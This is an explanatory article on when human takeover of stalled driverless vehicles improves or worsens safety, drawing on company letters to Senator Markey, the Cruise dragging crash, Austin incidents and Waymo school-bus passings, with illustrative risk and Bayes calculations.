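# Human takeover of stalled autonomous systems: when it restores safety and when it adds hazard

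## How a stalled machine comes under human control

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out a task without a person directing each step. They include driverless cars, many drones and spacecraft, and software agents that work through a job on a computer. A *stall* is a state in which such a system stops or holds back its next action because it cannot decide what to do, or because its makers do not allow it to decide alone. An *intervention* is any human act that changes what the stalled system does next, from giving a one-word answer to taking the steering wheel. An intervention can remove a danger or create one, so whether a person should step in depends on how the risk of leaving the machine as it is compares with the risk of the particular act that person can perform.

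The fullest recent record of how people take control of stalled machines comes from driverless road vehicles. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey opened an investigation and asked seven companies how their remote staff support vehicles on public roads. Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless trucks, replied in writing, as did May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The letters are the companies' own accounts and contain much more about design than about results.

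### From the trigger to the return

Motional gives the clearest worked example. A robotaxi enters a pickup and drop-off area and encounters unusual traffic controls. Its *automated driving system*, the hardware and software that drive the vehicle without a human driver, detects something out of the ordinary, which triggers human involvement. The car may have reached the edge of its *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed the system. Both terms come from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that also defines the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5.

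Everything afterwards depends on the machine recognizing that it needs help. The safety engineer Philip Koopman suggests in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that many robotaxi incidents happen because the vehicle did not detect that it was time to call for help. He gives no count, but the reasoning is compelling, because a machine that is confident in a wrong judgment does not stall.

In Motional's example, the car detects the problem and stops. The standard's term for this resting state is a *minimal risk condition*, and its definition has changed over time. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats the older wording, which defines it as a condition to which a user or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not be completed. The Stanford Center for Internet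 and Society (2022) summarizes the 2021 edition's definition as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a British standards glossary entry, uses "stable, stopped condition" and lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system and departure from the operational design domain among the reasons for ending a trip. The older wording and BSI's both give the purpose as lowering the risk of a collision, but neither requires the risk at the chosen spot to be small, and a stopped car can itself be a hazard.

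The stopped car sends a request to Motional's centre in Las Vegas, along with information about the scene and its proposed plan. An agent there studies the surroundings through the car's exterior cameras and sensors, but gets no images or sound from the cabin. The agent then approves the plan or suggests a different path. In Motional's example, the agent suggests two successive lane changes so that the car can get through in an outer lane instead of waiting for traffic to clear.

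After approval, the automated driving system checks its surroundings again before moving, and the car stays put if an object lies in the planned path. Waymo cites a filmed case in which one of its cars received a suggested route but waited because a cyclist was about to enter the path. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room. The remote agent then proposed that it merge back into the road, and the car merged and drove on.

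The last step is the return to autonomy. A *handover* is a transfer of control, and the information that goes with it, between machine and person in either direction. Motional says its procedure involves no transfer of control, because the automated driving system keeps control throughout and resumes the trip. If the agent cannot resolve the situation, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and Motional may send field staff.

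Not every request goes through all these steps. Waymo's vehicles request advice even when they could proceed with confidence, and the company says the vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A count of requests would therefore overstate the number of stalls. The causes also change over time. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, compared with about 6% now, and credits the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. Motional doesn't disclose the total number of interactions, so these shares show what agents spent their time on but not how often cars got stuck.

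Germany has put a similar sequence into law. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes it. A driverless vehicle must go to a minimal risk condition when it reaches its system limits or when continuing would break a traffic rule. In the second case, the vehicle may be able to proceed but stops because the rule forbids it. It then informs a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle offers or suggest another. The vehicle must check the chosen manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger someone. Before the vehicle leaves the minimal risk condition, the supervisor must also investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, a duty that the American letters do not describe.

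### Who decides and who moves the vehicle

J3016 distinguishes two kinds of remote help. In the 2021 wording, which Shi and colleagues quote, *remote assistance* is information or advice that a distant person gives so that a driverless vehicle can continue its trip when its driving system meets a situation "it cannot manage". *Remote driving* is performing part or all of the driving task in real time, including steering, braking and acceleration. The distinction is sound, but remote assistance covers acts with quite different risks, and neither term covers a person who walks up to the vehicle. Cases can be divided more finely by who decides and who moves the machine.

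| What the person does | Who decides | Who moves the vehicle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers its question | The person, on one point | The automated driving system | Saying whether a traffic light is red |
| Proposes a path | The person suggests; the system accepts, delays or refuses | The automated driving system | Two lane changes around a blocked stretch |
| Drives it remotely | The person, within set limits | The person, from a distance | Tesla staff moving a stuck car at low speed |
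| Takes control on the spot | The person | The person, at the vehicle | Field staff recovering a car by hand |
| Leaves it stopped | Nobody, for the moment | Nobody | A car waiting in its minimal risk condition |

The table includes leaving the vehicle alone because that option is always available and every intervention must improve on it. A *takeover* is an intervention in which the person's decision or control replaces the machine's. Remote driving and control on the spot both qualify. An answer can also qualify, on a narrow point, if the vehicle acts on the person's judgement of a traffic light instead of its own.

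Driving software senses the scene, plans a movement, and carries it out through the steering, throttle and brakes. Shi and colleagues distinguish assisting from driving by where the operator's input enters this process, regardless of the equipment on the operator's desk. Input that the vehicle processes at the sensing or planning stage is assistance, and input that goes directly to the controllers or actuators is driving. In their example, a vehicle has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and an operator with a steering wheel and pedals steers straight over it. If the software uses this only as evidence that the surface is clear, and then plans and executes its own movement, the operator has only assisted.

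According to the same paper, a remote assistant's advice can make the vehicle's own check unreliable. If the assistant marks an area as drivable where the vehicle has detected an object, the system may ignore the object. The advice may also take the vehicle outside its operational design domain, where its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. Shi and colleagues hold that the assistant must then monitor the vehicle continuously. An intervention can therefore meet every formal test for assistance and still leave a person as the main safeguard against a crash.

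### What the seven companies permit

Six of the seven companies say that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles. Aurora's specialists only give information and advice, and if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's agents suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle proposes, which may take it outside its pre-approved behaviour. The onboard system can reject, adjust or delay the agents' input. Nuro's staff provide what the company calls "limited, structured input", which its system overrides when it detects a risk. Zoox's staff, called tacticians, can see what the vehicle senses and its planned next move, and may suggest a path. Motional works as described above.

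Waymo separates its ordinary agents, whose exchanges with a vehicle typically last seconds, from an Event Response Team that deals with collisions, police, riders and towing. It has also built a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained member of that team could prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training and does not count it as remote driving. Whether it qualifies as remote driving under the test that Shi and colleagues propose would depend on how the car's software processes the prompt, which the letter does not explain.

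Tesla gives its operators more control. They can advise the vehicle, change its path, reboot its systems and order a "nudge", a short low-speed movement forwards or backwards. When they have exhausted the other options, they may take direct control if the driving system grants access, and can then drive at no more than 10 mph. Tesla says in one answer that the vehicle must be travelling at 2 mph or less before an operator takes over, and in another that it must be stationary. Tesla says it has this capability so that an operator can promptly move a car out of a compromising position without waiting for a first responder or a field representative. This is a valid safety argument, and it would also justify Waymo's shoulder tool. Its strength depends on how dangerous the car's position is and how well a remote operator can drive it, and remote driving has itself led to crashes.

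All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on their letters by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. There is a little outside evidence on other points. In 2025, Waymo commissioned the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit, among other things, whether its agents' work met the definition of remote assistance, and Waymo reports that it did. Such an audit can establish that agents advise and do not steer, but not that their advice is harmless.

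### Six roles for the people involved

The industry argues that remote staff should be treated as mere advisers because the danger is over before they get involved, and they only get the trip moving again. The AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, describes a vehicle that exceeds its design capabilities as going into a minimal risk condition, after which it can request help. The latest edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), is consistent with this argument. Its short description of Level 4 is automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

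Koopman thinks "driver or assistant?" is the wrong question. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, which he published as part of a collaboration with the journalist Junko Yoshida, he proposes his own scheme of six roles, each with an on-site and a remote version.

- An *operator* runs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering.
- A *supervisor* watches the automation and must step in when needed, even if the machine requests nothing.
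- A *decider* does not watch. The system requests a specific decision or an approval, and the decider gives it.
- A *responder* deals with an incident that is at least partly unstructured, such as a collision or a vehicle that is stuck.
- A person on *standby* stays alert and ready to assume one of the other roles within the time required.
- A *maintainer* inspects, charges, repairs and diagnoses the equipment.

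For stalls, the useful distinction is between a decider and a responder. A decider answers a question such as "Is that light red or green?" Once the request amounts to "what do I do now?", Koopman says, the person has become a responder, who needs open-ended problem-solving and perhaps a crew on the scene. Motional's agents may act as either. They do a decider's work when they approve the car's plan, but working out a different way through is closer to a responder's work. A Tesla employee who starts by answering a request and ends up driving the car has gone from decider to remote operator, with the duties of a conventional driver.

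Koopman argues that a system sure enough to act would not have requested a decision, so the decision affects what the vehicle does and the person who makes it owes due care. The companies reply that the vehicle can always refuse bad advice. This reply is strong when the advice is a path and the hazard is an object that the sensors can see. It is much weaker when the advice settles what the system could not make out, because the vehicle then has little information of its own to check the answer against, and remote staff have given wrong answers. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, says companies should develop, test and operate remote assistance as safety-critical until sufficient evidence shows otherwise. That seems the right default because the frequency of interventions is undisclosed.

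One of the six roles is nearly absent from the letters. No company describes remote staff whose job is to spot trouble and step in unasked. Waymo states that its agents do not watch vehicles for this purpose, and Zoox, which does monitor its fleet, does not involve its tacticians until a vehicle sends a request. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests, some from riders. Human control in these fleets almost always begins with a signal from the vehicle or someone inside it, so the vehicle must be able to choose an adequate place to stop on its own while it waits for a person to answer.

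## When staying stopped is safe and when it is not

Stopping is the usual fallback because a stationary vehicle cannot drive into anything. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) explains the minimal risk condition on the grounds that less movement means fewer interactions with other road users, and so fewer chances of a collision or an unsafe manoeuvre. Slowing down helps even before the car stops, because its kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. At 10 mph it has a quarter of the energy it has at 20 mph. If a car has a failing sensor, or software that cannot make sense of the scene, stopping prevents most of the harm the car itself could do.

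A stop also gives a person time to understand the situation. Koopman thinks that the often-quoted ten seconds may be enough for a driver who is ready to step in on an empty highway. If the car asks for help because the scene in front of it has become chaotic, he expects a person to need perhaps 45 seconds or a minute. Poor video or the lack of directional sound can make this even harder for a remote driver. These times are an engineer's estimates and were not measured, but even 45 seconds is too long for a person to rescue a car while it is moving, because at 25 mph it covers about 500 metres in that time. Koopman concludes that a person who drives only now and then may not be able to help reliably until the vehicle has made itself stable.

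Tandon and colleagues point out that the argument for stopping assumes the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Traffic can do so on a quiet street with a free kerb. Elsewhere, stopping may protect the car from its own mistakes but still endanger other people.

### Places where a stopped vehicle is a hazard

The safety of a car stopped in a live lane depends on the drivers approaching from behind. Stopping removes the car's own kinetic energy from a collision, but not the other vehicle's. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates US transport accidents, examined a crash in Philadelphia in which the driver of a Ford with partial automation failed to respond to stopped vehicles ahead. The driver was impaired, probably distracted by a phone, and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, which gave the car about two and a half times the energy it would have had at the limit.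 A robotaxi stopped in the same place would have had no more protection than the vehicles that were there.

The way a car stops also matters, because an abrupt stop doesn't give following traffic the warning that a gradual one does. In 2024 Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, recalled all 1,194 vehicles in its US fleet. Smart Cities Dive reports that their older software could make them brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or vehicle approached from behind, which increased the risk of a collision.

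Ramps combine both problems, since drivers on them are changing speed and often cannot see far ahead. Tandon and colleagues cite a storm in Austin, Texas, during which several driverless cars pulled over as designed. The cars partly blocked traffic, in one case around a ramp, and limited how far ahead human drivers could see. A police officer had to step in.

Streetcars and trains cannot go around a stalled car, though a bus sometimes can. San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 that robotaxis repeatedly made unplanned stops in travel lanes and held up buses, light rail and streetcars. Tandon and colleagues list no stall on a railway crossing, where the danger would be much greater because a train needs a long distance to brake. A car standing there is in little danger until a train approaches, and then in extreme danger, so a reassuring first look from a remote operator would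 be worth very little.

A stopped car that blocks an emergency route can harm a patient waiting for an ambulance far away, even without a collision. It can also interfere with the emergency work itself. Matt Holmes, a battalion chief in Austin's fire department, told council members about a Waymo that entered a fire scene in October 2025 and backed over a hose line. According to The Austin Chronicle, the car remained stuck after the line filled with pressurized water.

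Tandon and colleagues compiled cases of this kind into a table of eleven entries, drawing on news reports, documents from San Francisco's authorities, and a hearing of the California State Assembly's transport committee, which supplied five of the entries. They sorted the entries by which part of the driving software (perception, planning or control) seems to have fallen short. Seven entries have two labels, and control appears in seven entries, planning in six and perception in five.

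This sorting is informed guesswork because it relies on public descriptions rather than vehicle logs. To a bystander, a car that fails to recognize a fire engine looks much the same as one that recognizes it but cannot find a way to let it through. Some entries also fit the collection's subject only loosely. One is a car that drove away from police officers, another covers cars that drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires, and a third is a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine. Some of the eleven entries describe repeated events, so eleven is not the number of incidents.

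The paper describes its table as a small sample that aims to be representative, but it states no search method, so it cannot support that claim. News reports favour blockages that people film, while a car that waits at the kerb for forty seconds and drives off goes unreported. The paper therefore shows that bad stops happen in many settings, from storms to crime scenes, but not what share of all stops go badly.

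### A blocked ambulance in Austin

On 1 March 2026, a gunman in Austin's nightlife district killed three people and injured 15 others, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The first emergency call came at 1:58 am. An ambulance commander told the city council's committees that about eight minutes after that call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene.

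Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that the car was on its way to pick up a rider when it identified a road blockage and began a U-turn (*Austin 6th Street shooting*). When an ambulance appeared during the turn, the company said, the car "briefly yielded". Yielding to an ambulance is normally correct, but stopping halfway through a U-turn left the car sideways in the road, in the ambulance's way.

A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into a bystander's video. According to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026), he scanned a QR code on the side of the car with his phone to reach Waymo's specialists, disengaged the automated driving system, and drove the car into a nearby parking garage. The Texas Tribune reports that he did this within a minute and a half of arriving. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the car blocked the street for about a minute as the ambulance tried to pass, while police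 told Texas Public Radio (2026) that moving it took a few minutes. These times may differ because they measure different things, such as the ambulance's wait and the officer's work. The ambulance found another route, and its service said the episode had no significant impact on patient care.

The officer's takeover was about as safe as an intervention can be, because he could see the street around him, had to move the car only a short way, and had a clear place to put it. But it took up his attention during the response to a mass shooting.

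A second blockage that night received less publicity and may have been worse. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, and four or five Waymos stood at a nearby intersection with ambulances backing up behind them. Responders tried for several minutes to wave the cars on while the traffic light went through several cycles. The Austin Chronicle reports that the cars moved only after the responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance. According to the newspaper, the officials' assurance about patient care concerned the first blockage.

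Tandon and colleagues treat the Nueces Street case as a fallback stop, whereas Waymo's statement describes an ordinary yield that continued in a bad place. Engineers would address the first by choosing a better stopping place and the second by improving the rule for yielding. The public evidence does not show which description is correct. Waymo did not attend the council committees' public meeting in April and says it gave officials a confidential account of the event.

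### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The Austin car needed to move, but a robotaxi in a live lane in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023 needed to stay where it was. Cruise (2024) filed two investigation reports with California's utilities regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with officials and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes.

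A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with no passengers. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, and came to a stop 1.78 seconds after the impact. That stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The car then pulled forward to get out of traffic, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped for good 8.8 seconds after the impact.

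Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact had occurred. A frontal impact with a pedestrian should have triggered an emergency stop, but the software classified this one as a side impact, which called for a milder response of moving to the outermost lane before stopping. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision system relied on detected little of the woman except one raised leg, and the software miscalculated her position. The second error was in the map, which mislabelled the edge of the lane. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of the mislabelling the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop.

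Luck limited the harm, because the trapped woman's body resisted the car's motion and one wheel turned at a different speed from the others, a fault that led the software to stop the car. The software never recognized that a person was underneath, although her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. Without that fault, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

No one could have prevented the second movement remotely. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact and found the car already pulling over. Emergency crews reached the scene about eight minutes after the crash and used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it still. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

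Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects. He argues that it should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is known, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move so quickly because the company had been heavily criticized for robotaxis that stalled and blocked traffic. He offers no evidence that this influenced the design, but a company that judges itself only by how fast its cars clear the road will build cars that move when they should not.

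Cruise commissioned both reports, and Exponent's is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that they show the company in the best possible light. Their findings on the dragging still count against Cruise, and they match the company's own recall report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Cruise wrote there that the car tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary". Tandon and colleagues are wrong that the car came to a sudden stop that caused more harm, because the stop was the safe part of the sequence.

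Moving a stopped vehicle to a better place carries its own risk, whether or not a human makes the decision. No human ordered this pullover, so it was not an intervention in the usual sense, but a remote operator who saw a car standing in a traffic lane and told it to clear the road would have injured the woman in the same way.

### Comparing the cost of waiting and of acting

The two cases point in opposite directions, and a simple comparison explains why. Let h be the hazard that the stopped vehicle creates per minute, and T the number of minutes it would stay there if nobody intervened. Then:

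cost of waiting = h × T

An intervention has two costs. The person may make a mistake, with probability p, and the mistake would do an amount of harm H. The vehicle also goes on creating a hazard during the t minutes before the person acts. So:

cost of intervening = p × H + h × t

Hazard and harm must be in the same units, such as injuries weighted by severity. The following example uses invented values only to show how the comparison works. Suppose a person can act after one minute, the vehicle would otherwise stand for 20 minutes, the chance of an error is 2%, and an error would do 5 units of harm.

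| | Quiet dead end | Live lane |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard per minute (h) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Cost of waiting (h × T) | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Expected harm from an error (p × H) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hazard until the person acts (h × t) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Cost of intervening | 0.101 | 0.15 |

On the dead end, intervening is about five times as risky as waiting, while in the live lane, waiting is more than six times as risky as intervening. The operator, equipment and chance of a mistake are the same in both columns, so the difference is due to the location.

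Rearranging the two formulas shows that intervening is better when h is greater than p × H ÷ (T − t). With the invented values, this threshold is 0.1 ÷ 19, or about 0.005 per minute, which is roughly five times the hazard on the dead end and a tenth of the hazard in the lane.

The answer for the live lane depends on a long wait, so it is less certain than the table suggests. If the car would free itself within three minutes, waiting would be no more dangerous than intervening, even in a live lane. Waymo says its vehicles resolve most of their own requests, so the wait, T, may often be very short. An operator who rushes to help during such a short stall adds the risk of an error and saves almost no time.

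The answer also depends on how bad an error could be. After a collision, a person may be lying under the car, and moving it could kill them. If H were 500 instead of 5, the formula would give a harm of 10.05 for intervening in the live lane and 1.0 for waiting. The Cruise case was like this. The lane was a dangerous place to stay, but the possible harm from moving the car outweighed that danger until somebody had looked underneath.

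Spending another minute looking is often the best choice. It adds h to the expected harm, so it is worthwhile if it lowers p by more than h ÷ H. In the live lane with H at 5, the extra minute must lower the chance of an error by more than one percentage point. With H at 500, the threshold is a hundredth of a percentage point. Koopman's recommendation to wait briefly after a collision, even in heavy traffic, follows from the same arithmetic.

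The formulas treat the hazard as constant, but on Nueces Street it rose when the ambulance came and fell when the ambulance turned away. When conditions change, the operator has to add up the hazard minute by minute and, at a railway crossing, allow for a train that has not yet appeared. The formulas also assume that an intervention without an error ends the hazard, but a failed attempt may leave the vehicle where it was or in a worse place. They omit measures that lower h without moving the vehicle, such as having police divert traffic around it.

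Nobody appears to have measured h, p or H for stalled driverless vehicles. Estimating h would require data on how many minutes vehicles spend stopped in each kind of place and the resulting harm. Austin's public dashboard had logged 248 incidents with autonomous vehicles since 2023, but it mixes collisions, near misses and stalls, and the city does not independently verify the reports. Crash statistics cannot fill the gap because they would not include a blocked ambulance. The Texas Tribune counts 15,872 crashes in Travis County in 2024, of which the city recorded two that involved a self-driving car. Estimating p would require the number of errors and the number of interventions, and the latter is undisclosed. The Cruise crash shows how large H can be, but one severe case is not enough to estimate the average.

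The two times are easier to estimate. Operators can read t from their own logs, and the Austin video gives a rough value for one officer on one street. T is harder to estimate than t because once a person has moved the car, nobody can observe how long it would otherwise have stayed there. Companies could estimate T from similar stalls in which no one intervened, but none of the seven that answered Senator Markey published such figures.

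## Advice from a distance: when the machine asks and a person answers

When a remote person advises a vehicle rather than driving it, the advice does harm only if it is mistaken and the vehicle acts on it. The companies that answered Senator Edward J. Markey rely heavily on the vehicle to reject bad advice. According to his office, all seven claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The best public evidence on that claim, a school-bus case in Austin, Texas, counts against it.

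### How a doubt becomes a question

Driving software rarely labels a scene with certainty. It typically gives each possible reading of the sensor data a score, somewhat like a probability, and must then choose one movement. Doubt matters only if the competing readings call for different movements. For example, a car must stand still if a school bus's red lights are flashing and may drive on if they are not, but whether a parked van is white or silver doesn't affect what the car should do. A simple system would ask a person whenever no reading scored high enough to act on. Aurora and the other six companies do not give their thresholds in their letters.

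Waymo sends each request to an agent it has trained and certified for that type of question. The tasks in Waymo's letter range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. On average, the answer arrives within "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent needs to look and think. Waymo judges its agents by correctness and handling time, and Motional also measures how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Measuring speed keeps the cars moving, but it may also discourage agents from double-checking their answers.

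The agent's answer can enter the software at different points. An answer about a fact, such as the colour of a traffic light, updates the software's model of the scene, which the software then uses to plan. A suggested path goes to the planning stage as one more option to test. An approval lets the software carry out a plan it has already made.

Motional says that plans its agents have reviewed can also become training data, so that the fleet needs less help later. This is a sensible use of human judgement if somebody finds the wrong answers first, because otherwise the software may learn the agents' mistakes.

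### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which under Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo was coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

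The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

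The car had stopped safely and lawfully, and the person's wrong answer led it to break the law. If nobody had answered, the car would presumably have waited until the bus moved off or switched off its signals, as the law required.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its account does not describe what the agent saw. Senator Markey's office wonders whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. An ordinary delay of a fraction of a second seems an unlikely explanation, because the car had already stopped for the bus when it requested help and the stop arms were still out when it left. A picture frozen for much longer could explain the error, and so could the traffic. The first three cars drove between the Waymo and the bus and may have blocked the cameras' view. An agent who watched one driver after another go past might also have concluded that the signals were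 off.

The prompt is poorly worded regardless of what the agent saw, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "No" could mean either that it isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Separate questions would show which point the agent disputed. The agent also needs a way to answer "I can't tell", and the car should treat that answer as a reason to stay stopped.

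### What is known about the other passings

Waymo gave a different explanation for its earlier school-bus violations. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, the company traced them to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The new software could treat a car yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

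That explanation involves no remote staff. The January car had the corrected software, stayed where it was, and moved only after the agent replied. The update may have worked as Waymo intended and still not have prevented the violation, because it dealt with cases where the car moves off on its own, not those where a person gives it permission.

Nobody outside Waymo and the investigating agencies knows how many other passings involved a remote answer. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is a review of whether a recall solved the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, and the agency wants to find their causes. Its notice does not mention remote staff or give a number of incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the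 agency's filing, NHTSA marks the total as confidential.

The local figures also do not break down the violations by cause. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quoted the Austin district as counting 20 by 1 December 2025. According to NHTSA, in the Atlanta incident that prompted the first federal inquiry, a Waymo came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and drove around it. The agency does not say in its description whether the car had requested help.

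Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a citation requires a camera or a witness. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta depends on people who happen to see a violation. He also suggests, as a rough estimate, that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Plenty of people break the same rule, including the drivers who passed the bus on East Oltorf Street.

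Waymo could have avoided some of these questions. In November 2025 the Austin district asked it to stop operating in the district while children were getting on and off buses, until it had completed its updates and could guarantee compliance. The district told CBS News that the company refused. Koopman mentions two milder measures, putting safety drivers in the cars and using the buses' online tracking to avoid them. Waymo would have lost some business or convenience with any of these measures, but cars that stayed away from the buses wouldn't have needed an agent to tell them whether the lights were on.

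### Can the vehicle catch a wrong answer?

Zoox makes the companies' case most strongly, saying that even if a remote worker's information is out of date, the robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Aurora says its trucks follow a suggestion only if and when they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo says it tests whether each software release refuses unsafe paths as designed. It adds that agents are not there to prevent collisions in real time, because the car does that itself.

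Some evidence favours the companies. Motional reports that its remote assistance has never caused or contributed to a crash or near-miss. Senator Markey asked every company about such events, but Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential. Waymo replied five weeks after the Austin case. Zoox refers to its public crash reports, which it says would include any part that remote staff played in a reportable event, but a crash report would not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything.

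That promise is credible for a path with a cyclist in it, but the Austin agent answered a question of fact. A vehicle has access to reality only through its own sensors and software, and this one had requested help interpreting what they detected. Only the car's own assessment that the signals might be active could contradict the agent's answer, and the car either discarded that assessment or gave it too little weight.

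Waymo has a better reply, which it made about the earlier passings. It said the sensors that detect and avoid people remained fully functional while its cars drove past the buses. The same is probably true of the January case. A wrong answer about a bus's signals does not stop a car from detecting a child in the road, so it is much less dangerous than an instruction that switches off collision avoidance.

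However, the duty to stop for a school bus protects children whom a driver cannot yet see. Eleven days after the Austin case, an empty Waymo was driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old got out of one and hurried into the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. NHTSA (2026) adds that other children and a crossing guard were nearby.

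No school bus was involved, and the NTSB does not link remote staff to the cause of the collision. The case is relevant because the car's collision avoidance was working and could not prevent the impact. A child who steps out from behind a bus may leave a car just as little room, so for the children on East Oltorf Street, a car that stayed stopped would have been safer than one that relied on braking.

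### How much one answer should count

Whether a car should move after an agent answers "No" depends on the car's earlier estimate and the agent's reliability. Suppose a car has stopped for a bus and estimates an 80% probability that the bus's signals are active. It asks an agent who is right 98% of the time whether the signals are on. These numbers are invented and do not describe any company's software.

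In 1,000 such situations the signals are active 800 times, and the agent wrongly says "No" in 16 of them. The signals are off in the other 200, and the agent correctly says "No" in 196. The car therefore receives a "No" 212 times, and in 16 of those cases, or about 7.5%, the signals are active. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

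P(active | "No") = (0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98) = 0.016 ÷ 0.212 ≈ 0.075

Even if an agent makes a mistake only once in 50 answers, a "No" still leaves a chance of about one in 13 that the car is about to pass a bus with active signals. The car already had good evidence for a "Yes", and a surprising answer is more likely to be a mistake than an expected one.

Suppose the car asks a second agent, whose mistakes are independent of the first agent's, and this agent also says "No". The probability that the signals are active then falls to about 0.2%. If the second agent's mistakes are not independent, the probability falls much less, as the last row of the table shows.

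| When the car moves | Passes a bus with active signals, per 1,000 situations | Waits although the signals are off | Chance that the signals are active when it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, until the bus leaves | 0 | 200 | – |
| After one "No" | 16 | 4 | 7.5% |
| After two independent "No"s | 0.3 | 8 | 0.2% |
| After two "No"s from the same image | 8 | 6 | 4% |

In 1,000 situations, moving after one "No" avoids 196 needless waits compared with always waiting, but it causes 16 illegal passings. That trade is not worth making if a wait lasts only as long as the bus is stopped and a passing endangers a child. Asking a second, independent agent adds four needless waits and prevents nearly all the illegal passings.

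When two people look at the same image, their errors are not independent, because whatever misleads one can mislead the other. A passing car may hide the stop arms from both, or glare may wash out the lights. The last row assumes that half of each agent's errors come from images that would fool anybody and half from personal slips. The second agent then catches most of the slips but none of the errors caused by the image, and adding more agents would not help with those.

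To get a more independent check, the car has to send the second agent different evidence, such as a later image or a view from another camera. It can also ask whether the stop arms are out instead of repeating the question about active signals. The second agent should not see the first agent's answer. These changes don't guarantee independence, since dirt on a lens can spoil every image from that camera, but each removes some of the ways both agents could make the same mistake.

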